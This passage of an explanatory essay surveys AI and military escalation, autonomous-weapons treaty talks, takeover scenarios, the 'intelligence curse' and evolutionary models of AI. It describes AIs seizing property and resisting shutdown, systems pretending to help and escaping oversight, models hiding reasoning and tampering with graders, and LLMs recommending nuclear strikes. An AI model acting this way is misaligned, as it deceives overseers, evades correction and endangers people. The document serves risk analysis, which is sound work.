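Part of the difference arises because a war game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If GPT-5.2 had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games, well below the 64% that Payne found. The rest of the difference probably comes from how the games worked. The models faced opponents who also escalated, and in some scenarios the models were told that their opportunity might not come again, which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage.

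The models were also inconsistent. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five answers to the same prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), though this may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

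*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compared English with Japanese and found that even the language of the question can change the answer. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a crisis over Greenland. Instructions that emphasised coercion made all eight models escalate more, while appeals to norms strongly reduced escalation. So developers and armies can probably make models more restrained, but whoever writes the instructions can also make them more aggressive.

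These results don't show what a military system would do in a real war. Payne's countries were fictional, and Jensen and colleagues' models had to choose from a fixed list of options that didn't include asking for more information. Neither experiment compared the models with human players. The results are better evidence that a model's advice can change for reasons its users don't notice. A general with hours to spare could ask the same question many times to see whether the answers agreed, but she might not have time during an attack.

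### Which game are states playing?

How reliance on AI would weaken human control probably depends on the weapon. When a cheap drone attacks the wrong vehicle, its owner loses one drone, and the people in the vehicle suffer most of the harm. A state at war may accept many such mistakes to get past enemy jamming. This looks like the prisoner's dilemma, and so does the fighting in Ukraine, where a side that waits for perfectly reliable weapons could lose territory.

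An automated nuclear force could destroy its owner by mistake, so a state would gain very little by being the only one to have it. That makes this case closer to the stag hunt. The promises to keep people in control of nuclear decisions fit this idea, although they take little effort to make and nobody can easily check them. Systems that suggest targets or plan campaigns fall in between. They can give an army a large advantage, but the war games suggest their advice may be too erratic to follow without checking.

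The game could also change as AI improves. In the table, mutual restraint is stable only while a side that automates alone gets less than 3. If engineers made the weapons reliable enough to raise that payoff to 3.5, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. Better safety engineering would then prevent accidents but also remove a reason for keeping people in control.

### Talks on a treaty

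Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. In November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years working on an international instrument, but did not agree that it would be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

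Most countries wanted more. In October, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel as an opponent. Ukraine has unusually strong reasons to want such weapons, but LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that it was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

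The major powers' opposition to binding rules could mean they think they are playing either game. A state would reject the rules in the prisoner's dilemma because it wanted to automate, but it might also reject them in the stag hunt because it expected its rivals to cheat, in which case better verification could change its mind.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that AI researchers should lead the work of making verification possible. Nuclear inspectors can often measure something physical. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has an equivalent test for AI. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may have identical hardware, and the owner could install different software after the inspectors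 left.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states could agree to let inspectors see some of a system's code, training data or logs. They also propose research into whether monitoring the computing power that armed forces use for AI could reveal dangerous systems. Such monitoring might work for large planning systems, but it would probably miss many autonomous weapons, because a drone doesn't need much computing power to recognise a tank. States could start with less ambitious steps, such as telling each other more about what they are developing.

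The paper also gives reasons this might fail. Inspections can reveal weaknesses to an enemy. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no formal verification system after decades of talks, partly because the same research has both peaceful and military uses, which is also true of AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. AI researchers could help by inventing better tests, but they can't make governments want restraint, so their work would help most where states already prefer mutual restraint and mainly lack trust in each other.

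Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that countries might insist that their adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons. This makes sense if a malfunction in the enemy's army could start a war that neither government wanted, even though a state usually wants its enemy's army to be worse.

### If every army were automated

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that the race could end at supremacy in production, where machines would outdo people at fighting as well as at making things. Every country would rely wholly on an automated military, and Cotra thinks AI systems could then trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

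A country couldn't safely switch off its machines on its own, because its human soldiers would be defenceless against an enemy whose machines were better at everything. Each country would be safer if all of them switched off their machines together, but each would need to know that the others had done it. A country that secretly kept a small part of its automated force could defeat every country that had honoured the agreement, so inspections would have to be far more reliable than they need to be today.

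Nuclear weapons under human control might protect a country that gave up military AI, because even an enemy with an excellent robot army couldn't stop them from destroying its cities. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that advanced AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers or shoot down the missiles. An arsenal that an enemy could destroy or block would no longer deter that enemy.

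Cotra's end state also depends on AI becoming far better than people at physical work, which Lee doubts will happen soon. But countries could become unable to stop relying on AI in war well before then. An army that gave up aircraft or radios today while its rivals kept theirs would be much easier to defeat, even though people operate both.

### Would numbers be enough?

Cotra's claim about a takeover assumes that AI would by then be better than people at almost everything. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation now called Coefficient Giving, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could win through numbers even if they were no smarter than people.

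His argument starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and they could research how to run more copies on the same hardware, so their number might reach billions.

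Karnofsky thinks AI systems could stop people from switching off their servers by getting control of property where they could run safely, perhaps bribing or threatening people to rent it for them. They could then design weapons and build robots there. If armies already used AI to operate their drones, the systems might defend the site with those instead.

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between AI systems held by many companies and countries wouldn't protect people if those systems had different goals from humans and were willing to work together. Even if no one system could defeat everybody, the outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

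But he assumes this cooperation for the sake of argument, and rivalry between armies makes it the most doubtful part of his scenario. Suppose three hostile powers each ran 100 million copies. If one power's AI rebelled alone, it would face the other two powers' 200 million copies as well as the world's human soldiers. It would do better to recruit the other AIs, but their owners would have trained them to detect and resist enemy systems, and any of them could report the plan. AI systems with different goals would also have reasons to distrust each other, as the states do.

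Rivalry would protect people less if the three powers used copies of the same model, or models trained in similar ways, because a fault that made one army rebel might affect all three. Even if the armies never joined forces, people could defend themselves against a rebellious AI army only by relying on another AI army.

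## Would governments still answer to citizens they no longer need?

An AI army that obeyed its government perfectly would create a different danger, because the government would no longer need its own people to fight for it. If AI also did most of the work, the government would hardly need them to pay for the army either.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, which people have through votes and purchases, from implicit influence, which they have because institutions need their work. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if nobody votes. Implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

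Citizens' explicit influence, such as voting, partly depends on the government needing their cooperation. Suppose a president loses an election and refuses to leave. The vote alone can't remove her, but she will struggle to govern if clerks ignore her orders, workers strike and the police refuse to arrest her opponent. If obedient machines did all of these jobs, the election result would be much harder to enforce.

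### Taxpayers

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that European rulers built up their states largely to fight wars. Wars took money and men, and rulers who couldn't seize enough of either had to bargain for them. In 1640, for example, Charles I of England needed money to fight the Scots, so he recalled Parliament after ruling without it for eleven years. Parliament used the opportunity to limit his powers. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar pressure in South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments needed educated workers. Both became democracies about two generations later.

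AI would weaken this bargaining power by changing who funds the government. Suppose taxes on what workers earn and spend provide $90 of every $100 a government collects. A strike that halved those taxes would cost the government $45. If AI companies provided $95 and everyone else $5, the same strike would cost it $2.50.

### Soldiers and police

Governments have also needed people to fight. Many of the British men who fought in the First World War could not vote until 1918, when Parliament gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and many women over 30. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in the 1950s that societies tend to become more equal when a larger share of the population bears arms.

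Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) give a much older example in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers. Power then spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

But mass armies can't be the whole explanation. Prussia conscripted young men from 1814, yet from 1849 until 1918 its voting system gave rich taxpayers far more weight than poor ones. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and with no plan to make them soldiers.

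Soldiers can also refuse to act against their own people. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power, but officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. But a single refusal may achieve nothing. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, so other officers took the army into the city. A military court sent Xu to prison.

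With machines, a ruler would need fewer people to agree to use force against citizens. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 soldiers and only 500 of them would fire on a crowd. Those 500 couldn't hold a capital city with rifles, but they might if each could direct 100 armed drones. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it had properly started.

### Officials

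Officials have less dramatic ways to resist. Laws leave gaps, and officials decide how to fill them. In 1940 Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese consul in Lithuania, gave transit visas to thousands of Jewish refugees who didn't meet his government's conditions. But officials have also used their discretion to do harm. In the American South, registrars failed Black citizens on literacy tests and registered white citizens whose answers were no better.

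Replacing officials with AI could make a government fairer. Kulveit and colleagues accept that it might reduce corruption and improve public services, and that citizens might be pleased with the results. But they worry about losing officials who can resist a policy. A government now needs thousands of people to carry out a policy, and some of them will object, delay or leak it to a newspaper. An AI system could apply a new rule to every case overnight. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, the laws might become so complicated that citizens would need AI to find out what their rights were.

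### What oil has done to governments

No country has replaced its taxpayers with AI, but some governments already get much of their money from oil. Political scientists call a country that relies on such income a rentier state. If governments answer to citizens because they need their taxes, oil money should make governments less democratic.

Ross (2001) tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its oil exports as a share of its economy five years earlier. He adjusted for income, the size of the Muslim population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), and the country's earlier level of democracy. He estimated that oil would lower the score of a country as reliant on it as Angola or Kuwait by about 1.5 points.

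The results only modestly support the idea that taxes are the reason. When Ross added a measure of how much revenue came from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding government spending shrank it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. These were crude tests on smaller sets of countries, but they leave most of the effect unexplained.

Another, more basic problem was that comparing different countries can mistake older differences between them for effects of oil. Suppose a country with oil scores 2 for democracy, while one without oil scores 8. If the first country also scored 2 before anyone found oil there, something else must explain the six-point difference, such as its history as an absolute monarchy. Researchers can deal with this by using "fixed effects", which in practice means comparing each country with itself at different times. Ross reported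 in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) based their case on such comparisons, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil or minerals made countries less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on these resources, they thought at most eight might have suffered politically.

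In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data. No country produced much oil before 1918, so the first century of data contains no evidence about its effects. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it, and about five times as often as the biggest producers. The post-1980 effect remained when Andersen and Ross used fixed effects. Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but the reply is more convincing because it uses his opponents' data.

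They also criticised the count of 53 countries because it covered only oil states and so had no control group. Many oil states had become more democratic over time, but countries without oil had improved much more.

Later studies still disagree about whether oil holds back democracy. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (Cassidy, 2019) found that it does. Cassidy estimated the effect using the location of sedimentary basins, where oil can form, because politics can't change a country's geology. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and freedom. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) reports no consensus that a political resource curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive.

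The evidence that oil destroys existing democracies is weaker. Masi and Ricciuti call this research ambiguous, and several of the studies they review find that oil makes democracies more stable. According to Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels*, Guyana, which began pumping large amounts of oil in 2019, has not followed the pattern of the resource curse.

Norway is the most famous exception. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, yet the country remains one of the world's most democratic. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden warns against treating Norway as a model, because it already had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press when it found oil. Norway is also a poor test of what would happen if a government stopped needing people. Only about 30% of the government's revenue comes from oil, and Norwegians still do the work, pay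 taxes, and staff the army and the ministries.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply the comparison with oil to AI. They use the term "intelligence curse" to mean that governments and companies will lose their incentive to invest in people once AI can do the work they need done. If educating a child costs a government $150,000 and raises the tax she will pay over her life by $250,000, her schooling pays for itself. But if no employer will ever need her, the government gets nothing back and needs some other reason to educate her.

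Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to build up other industries, but AI keeps improving. Oil states also need human soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

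Drago and Laine also compare Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has vast mineral wealth and extreme poverty. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essays objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways. Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which they also discuss, are a better pair. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades, and both earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

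A government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think this depends on whether rulers feel threatened, and that Oman's rulers spent money on welfare because they feared revolt. Rulers with an army of machines would have much less to fear, so a state made rich by AI might not be generous to its citizens.

The history of oil also suggests that the effect of AI will depend on who collects the profits. Oil made little difference to democracy while foreign companies kept most of the money. A country without large AI companies might similarly get little revenue from AI, and its government would still depend on what its people earned. If their wages collapsed, the government would become poor too.

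### Why a state income might not be enough

If wages fall, governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would solve an economic problem by making people more dependent on the state. If a hospital fires a nurse for speaking at a protest, another hospital may hire her. If she lives on a government payment and the government stops it, she has no other income. Even if the payment made her twice as rich as she was when she worked, she would depend on the government and no longer have any economic power over it.

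The government would meanwhile depend on the AI companies. If three companies paid 60% of its revenue, ministers would have to listen when those companies objected to a new rule or a higher tax. The companies could use favourable laws to grow further, which would make the government need them more. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. The state's ability to restrain business and consumers' ability to restrain the state could fail together, because the same technology would make people less necessary to both the state and business.

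David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper with Kulveit, described another problem to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025. When people earn their own living, one person's success usually doesn't make others poorer. But if everyone lives on shares of a fixed budget, more for one group means less for another, so each group has a reason to want the others silenced. He conceded that people might instead work together to get a bigger budget.

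A payment from the state can give people some security. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The governor roughly halved it in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. But the cut was very unpopular, and the next governor won his election after promising bigger payments. A dividend that everyone receives creates a large group of voters who will defend it, as long as their votes still count.

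Drago and Laine also argue that a country that paid its people an income might fall behind one that didn't. This is less persuasive if AI makes countries very rich. Suppose households consume 60% of a country's output today. If its economy became 20 times as large, keeping everyone at their present standard of living would take only 3% of output. A rival could gain a little by letting its people starve, but probably not enough to decide a war. Competition is more likely to make governments hand over decisions to AI than to make them stop feeding people.

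### Would rights outlast the need?

Being necessary gives people power only if they can withhold their work. American slaveholders needed the people they enslaved but treated them appallingly, because law and violence stopped those people from leaving. Duvenaud's remark to Wiblin that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed" is therefore too optimistic about the past.

Governments also give rights to people they don't need. Pensioners produce little that anyone can tax, yet pensions are among the largest items in many rich countries' budgets. People whose disabilities prevent them from ever working can vote and go to court. India's 1950 constitution gave all adults the vote when most couldn't read, which is hard to explain as a response to the state's need for an educated workforce.

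These are strong objections to the idea that governments care only about what people can produce, but they don't settle what would happen if AI did nearly all the work. Pensioners used to work, and today's workers expect to become pensioners. If the state abandoned disabled people, it would anger their relatives and friends, who have jobs and vote. Both groups are protected partly by people whose work the economy still needs. Nobody knows how well that protection would hold up if the economy no longer needed anyone's work.

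Constitutions and habits could keep democracies going for a long time anyway. A judge may uphold free speech because she believes in it, without considering its effect on the economy. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, though they expect incentives to outweigh it eventually. But democracies do sometimes collapse, and implicit influence, such as the ability to strike or refuse orders, may matter most after people have lost their votes.

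If dictatorships became democracies less often, there could be far fewer democracies in the long run. Suppose that each year 1% of democracies collapse and 3% of dictatorships become democracies. Eventually, 75% of countries would be democracies. If dictatorships became democracies half as often, roughly the difference Andersen and Ross found for oil states after 1980, the figure would fall to 60%. At a fifth of the original rate, which is closer to their result for the biggest producers, it would be 37.5%.

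If AI made dictatorships permanent, every democracy would eventually disappear unless the risk of collapse fell to zero. How long this took would depend on how strong democratic constitutions and habits were when AI arrived. If each democracy had a 1% risk of collapse every year, half of today's democracies would be gone in about 70 years, compared with almost 700 years if the risk were 0.1%.

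## What does the way humans treat other species show about AI?

Wild animals have lived for thousands of years alongside humans, who are more powerful and mostly don't need them. The animals have no economic, military or political power over humans. Their history is some of the best evidence of how a dominant group treats others it doesn't depend on, and people who worry about AI often cite it.

Humans have rarely harmed other species out of hatred. A farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat usually has nothing against the frogs. He has a use for the land, he can take it, and he gives the frogs' needs little or no weight. For the comparison to hold, AI systems would need to have a use for something people need, be able to take it, and pursue goals that gave people too little weight.

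### How much humans have taken

Humans make up 36% of the weight of the world's mammals, and their livestock and pets another 59%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Wild mammals, from mice to whales, make up the remaining 5%. The shares come from *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), a census by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues that estimated livestock at about 630 million tonnes, humans at 390 million and wild marine mammals at 40 million. The Weizmann Institute, which ran the census, puts wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes.

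The figure for wild land mammals is the least certain. Critics used measurements of local population density to estimate that 158 species alone weighed 55 million tonnes. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that ten species made up about 85% of this weight and that the method gives unreasonably high population estimates. Even if 55 million tonnes were right, wild mammals would still make up less than a tenth of the total.

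*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. Since then, the wild total has fallen by more than half, while people and their domesticated mammals have grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. That gain of some 900 million tonnes is far more than wild mammals had to lose, and most of it came from fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and better crops, which let people produce far more food.

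Humans greatly increased the amount of food available to mammals, but wild mammals ended up with less. The extra food went to people and their animals, and some of the land used to grow it had been wild. This is a reason to doubt that AI will make resources so abundant that nobody has to compete for them.

The ecologist Fridolin Krausmann and others estimated in 2013 that people also appropriated 25% of the yearly plant growth that land could naturally support, up from 13% in 1910. Their figure includes crops, wood and grazing, as well as growth that people prevent by replacing forests with roads or less productive fields. Over the same period, the human population grew about fourfold and the economy much more, so people became more efficient, but the share they appropriated still almost doubled.

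Habitat loss is the main cause of species decline on land, according to IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity. The review *Livestock–wildlife interactions* (2024) notes that livestock production alone occupies more than a quarter of the world's land. But the causes of past extinctions were more varied. IPBES found that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions, often on islands where ships had brought rats and cats. Hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow for its meat within about 30 years of its discovery in 1741. A few species were hated, such as the thylacine, a marsupial predator that Tasmania's government paid people to kill because farmers blamed it for attacks on sheep.

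Competition for land is therefore only one part of the comparison. The rats are more like the possible side effects of a machine economy, such as pollution or an escaped engineered organism. Hunting seems less relevant, since machines would have little use for human bodies.

### Gorillas and marsupials

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas and humans share ancestors that lived roughly ten million years ago. Humans became far more intelligent, and gorillas now survive only where humans allow them to. Russell asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

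Gorillas are stronger than people, but their strength has not protected them from a species that plans better. But intelligence took a long time to make humans dominant. People have had brains of roughly today's size for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time they were rare. They probably helped wipe out many large animals, but the biggest changes came after they invented farming and, much later, began burning coal and oil. AI systems could move faster, because they start with most of what people have written down. They would still need mines, factories and power stations, which Cotra and Lee expect machines to master at very different speeds.

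Moravec's example is about competition rather than control. In a passage from *Robot* that Joy quoted, he wrote that South America was populated by marsupials, including pouched versions of rats, deer and tigers, until the Isthmus of Panama rose and connected it to North America. He claimed that placental mammals from the north, which had slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, then eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He expected robots to do the same to people in a completely free market.

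This account is badly out of date. The isthmus formed about three million years ago, and the exchange of species went on for millions of years. Most of South America's large plant-eaters were placental mammals, such as giant ground sloths and the rhino-like toxodonts, rather than marsupials. Its big mammalian predators, the sparassodonts, were close relatives of marsupials. The fossils suggest that they had declined and probably died out before northern cats and dogs became established, perhaps because the climate and landscape had changed. In that case, the newcomers filled a gap that already existed.

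Northern mammals did do better overall. The palaeontologist Juan Carrillo and others found in 2020 that this was because mammals of South American origin went extinct at unusually high rates, but competition is only one possible reason. Some southern mammals also spread north, including ground sloths, armadillos and opossums, and roughly a hundred species of marsupial still live in South America. Toxodonts and ground sloths lived alongside the northern arrivals for more than two million years and died out on the mainland only about 12,000 years ago, after humans had arrived. Their extinction would have been a better example for Moravec.

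### When can competitors coexist?

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently developed the standard equations for competition between two species in the 1920s. Balciunas (2007), in *The logistic equation and a critique of the theory of natural selection*, sets them out in general form. For humans and AI, they become:

dH/dt = r_H H (1 − (H + aA) / K_H)

dA/dt = r_A A (1 − (A + bH) / K_A)

H is the number of humans, A is the number of AI units, and dH/dt and dA/dt are how fast these numbers change. The growth rates r_H and r_A apply when there is plenty of room. The carrying capacities K_H and K_A are the largest populations of humans and AI units that the environment could support if the other were absent. The coefficient a is how much of the room for humans one AI unit takes up, and b is how much of the room for AI units one human takes up.

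Suppose, in invented units, that the world could support 10 humans or 100 AI units, and that each human takes up as much AI room as one AI unit does (b = 1). If each AI unit takes up 0.2 units of human room (a = 0.2), 100 AI units take up 20 units, but only 10 exist, so the human population shrinks to zero. If a is 0.05, they take up only 5, so some humans can survive. The human population H and the AI population A then stop changing when H + 0.05A = 10 and A + H = 100, which gives about 5.3 humans and 94.7 AI units.

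Humans persist if a is below K_H / K_A, or 0.1, and disappear if it is above. The outcome depends on how much the two populations' needs overlap and on their carrying capacities. It doesn't depend on intelligence or on either population's growth rate, so AI that copied itself a thousand times faster would reach the same result sooner.

Intelligence could still matter by changing those numbers. Smarter AI might find ways to support more machines, and if K_A rose from 100 to 200, humans would disappear even if a were only 0.05. A small overlap therefore wouldn't protect humans from an AI population that keeps growing. But AI could also raise K_H by producing more food. If K_H rose to 30 while a stayed at 0.2 and K_A at 100, the human population would eventually reach 12.5, more than the 10 the world could support without AI.

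Squirrels in Britain show why overlap between species' needs matters. Grey squirrels, which people introduced from North America in the 1870s, have replaced red squirrels in most of England and Wales. Greys get more nutrition from acorns and do especially well in broadleaved woods. Reds have survived better in conifer forests, where greys have less of an advantage. But greys also carry a virus that kills reds, so competition for food isn't the only reason greys have replaced them.

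The equations also assume that conditions never change. Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, simulated two species that ate the same food and differed only in how readily they reproduced. In a permanent summer, the faster breeder eliminated the slower one in every run. When winters alternated with summers, the two could sometimes live together for a very long time because the slower breeder stored more food for the winter, though this happened only in a narrow range of conditions. The simulation shows that the fastest-growing competitor doesn't always win when hard times come regularly.

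### Would selection favour AI that harms people?

The competition equations treat all AI units as identical. But if AI systems differ, some kinds will spread more than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour systems that spread at people's expense. AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, they pass on traits when developers base new versions on old ones, and some traits help them spread.

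Suppose two companies sell AI managers, and only one of these AIs misleads regulators whenever it can get away with it. If firms that use the dishonest AI make more money, other firms will buy it and its developer will base the next version on it, so it will spread even if nobody wants AI to be dishonest. Hendrycks also doubts that the forces which made animals cooperate would protect people. Animals often help their relatives, but AI systems would resemble each other more than they resembled humans. Animals also help those who can return the favour, but people might have little to offer AI.

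One reply to Hendrycks is that selection among AI systems isn't blind. Developers decide what to build and copy, and they can reject a profitable system because it is dangerous. However, breeders also choose what to select, and they sometimes get traits they don't want. Poultry breeders who picked the hens that laid the most eggs also got more aggressive hens, because a hen can lay more eggs than her neighbours by bullying them. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir bred from whole cages that laid well instead of from the best individuals, and deaths fell sharply within a few generations. This example supports both Hendrycks and his critics, because selection for output can favour harmful behaviour, but a breeder who notices can select for something better.

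For AI, this depends on how well developers can recognise bad behaviour. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe a model in which developers limit the copying of any system they judge to be selfish. In one example, helping people reduces a system's growth by 10%, and the developers misjudge one system in ten. Pretending to help reduces growth by 15% but always fools the developers. Escaping to computers outside their control reduces it by 20%.

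Systems that really help people spread fastest only when the penalty cuts copying by between about 12% and 56%. A 30% cut therefore favours them, but a 90% cut favours systems that only pretend to help, because helpful systems are sometimes penalised by mistake and pretenders never are. The upper limit depends on how often these mistakes happen. With an error rate of one in twenty, the same formula gives no upper limit, and even a total ban on copying would favour helpful systems over pretenders.

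Lo and Zhao cite two cases in which AI systems evaded checks. When developers penalised AI systems for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong pressure led the systems to hide it instead of stopping. In a 2026 test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These cases make the pretenders in the model more plausible. But people found out in both cases, so AI systems can't yet deceive their evaluators as reliably as the model assumes.

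### A model of people and AI evolving together

Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao mainly wanted to test Butler's idea that machines would treat people kindly as long as the machines needed them. In their draft, dated 18 November 2026, they consider what would happen if people could help some systems but didn't directly control which ones got copied.

The basic unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a model. Instances that behave in the same way form a lineage, such as a family of models. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year, an instance can put all its resources into making more copies or give up a fraction c of those resources to help people. Because instances in a lineage share software and infrastructure, a single failure can hit all of them, and this happens with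 probability p in each cycle. After such a failure, instances survive only if people restore them or the lineage can repair itself.

People try to restore the instances that helped them. They restore a helpful instance with probability s, which is more than half, and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. Let h be the lineage's ability to repair itself divided by people's ability to repair it. If people offer no other rewards, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when this share of its activity helps people:

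f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

Selection favours no help if the result is below 0 and constant help if it is above 1. Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times but saves more of its instances after a failure.

Suppose a failure happens in 2% of cycles and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. If people never make mistakes and the lineage can't repair itself, f is 20%. If people are right 95% of the time, f falls to about 15%. If the lineage also develops a tenth of people's ability to repair it, f drops below 4%. So dependence on people makes AI helpful only if people direct their help accurately and AI remains almost unable to manage without it.

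Lo and Zhao then assume that the human population grows at the rate

g = γ + Λ(f β₊ − (1 − f) β₋)

Here γ is how fast people would multiply without AI, β₊ is the benefit from helpful AI activity, and β₋ is the harm from selfish activity. Λ measures how strongly AI affects people, and it rises with the number of AI instances per person. If AI can outgrow humans without their help, people keep multiplying in the long run when f is greater than

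f_req = (β₋ − γ/Λ_max) / (β₊ + β₋)

where Λ_max is the level that Λ approaches as AI becomes very abundant. If benefit and harm are equally strong and Λ can rise without limit, more than half of AI activity must help people. With f at 20%, the human population would shrink towards zero, even though AI was still doing some good. If Λ levels off early enough, f_req is negative, and people keep multiplying however AI behaves.

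The result changes if AI can't repair itself at all. As the number of people falls, they can repair less, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. The harm to people then shrinks, and their numbers can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population can't dwindle to nothing in this case, provided there is a limit on how strongly AI can affect people. This supports a weaker form of Butler's idea, in which machines that need people may treat them badly but can't eliminate them.

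In cases between these, luck can decide the outcome. In one set of simulations, AI could repair itself, but it had more reason to help people when there were more of them. Early failures held AI back and gave the human population time to grow. All 1,000 runs began with identical conditions and differed only in when failures happened. In 52% of them, the human population got far enough ahead to keep growing.

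Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of values for AI that couldn't repair itself. AI was helpful enough to meet the required share in only 2.4% of them. This rose to 36% when people also gave AI a 20% bonus in normal times, aimed mostly at helpful instances. Without the bonus, it rose to 99.7% when four of the ranges used for the values were more favourable to people. The ranges are illustrative, so none of these figures is the probability that humans will survive.

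The pessimistic results depend on the assumption that helping people slows AI's growth. AI systems now get more computing power largely because people pay for their help. In the model, if well-aimed rewards make up for the growth lost by helping, always helping becomes AI's best strategy even when failures are rare. This case seems closer to today's market than the examples in which AI depends on people only for repairs, but that would change if AI systems earned most of their resources from other machines.

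The model also has a free-rider problem. Telling helpful AI from selfish AI takes effort, but everyone may benefit from it, so people who don't make the effort multiply faster than those who do. Lo and Zhao treat this effort as an inherited trait, but in reality a government could make free riders contribute by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors, as it does for food safety.

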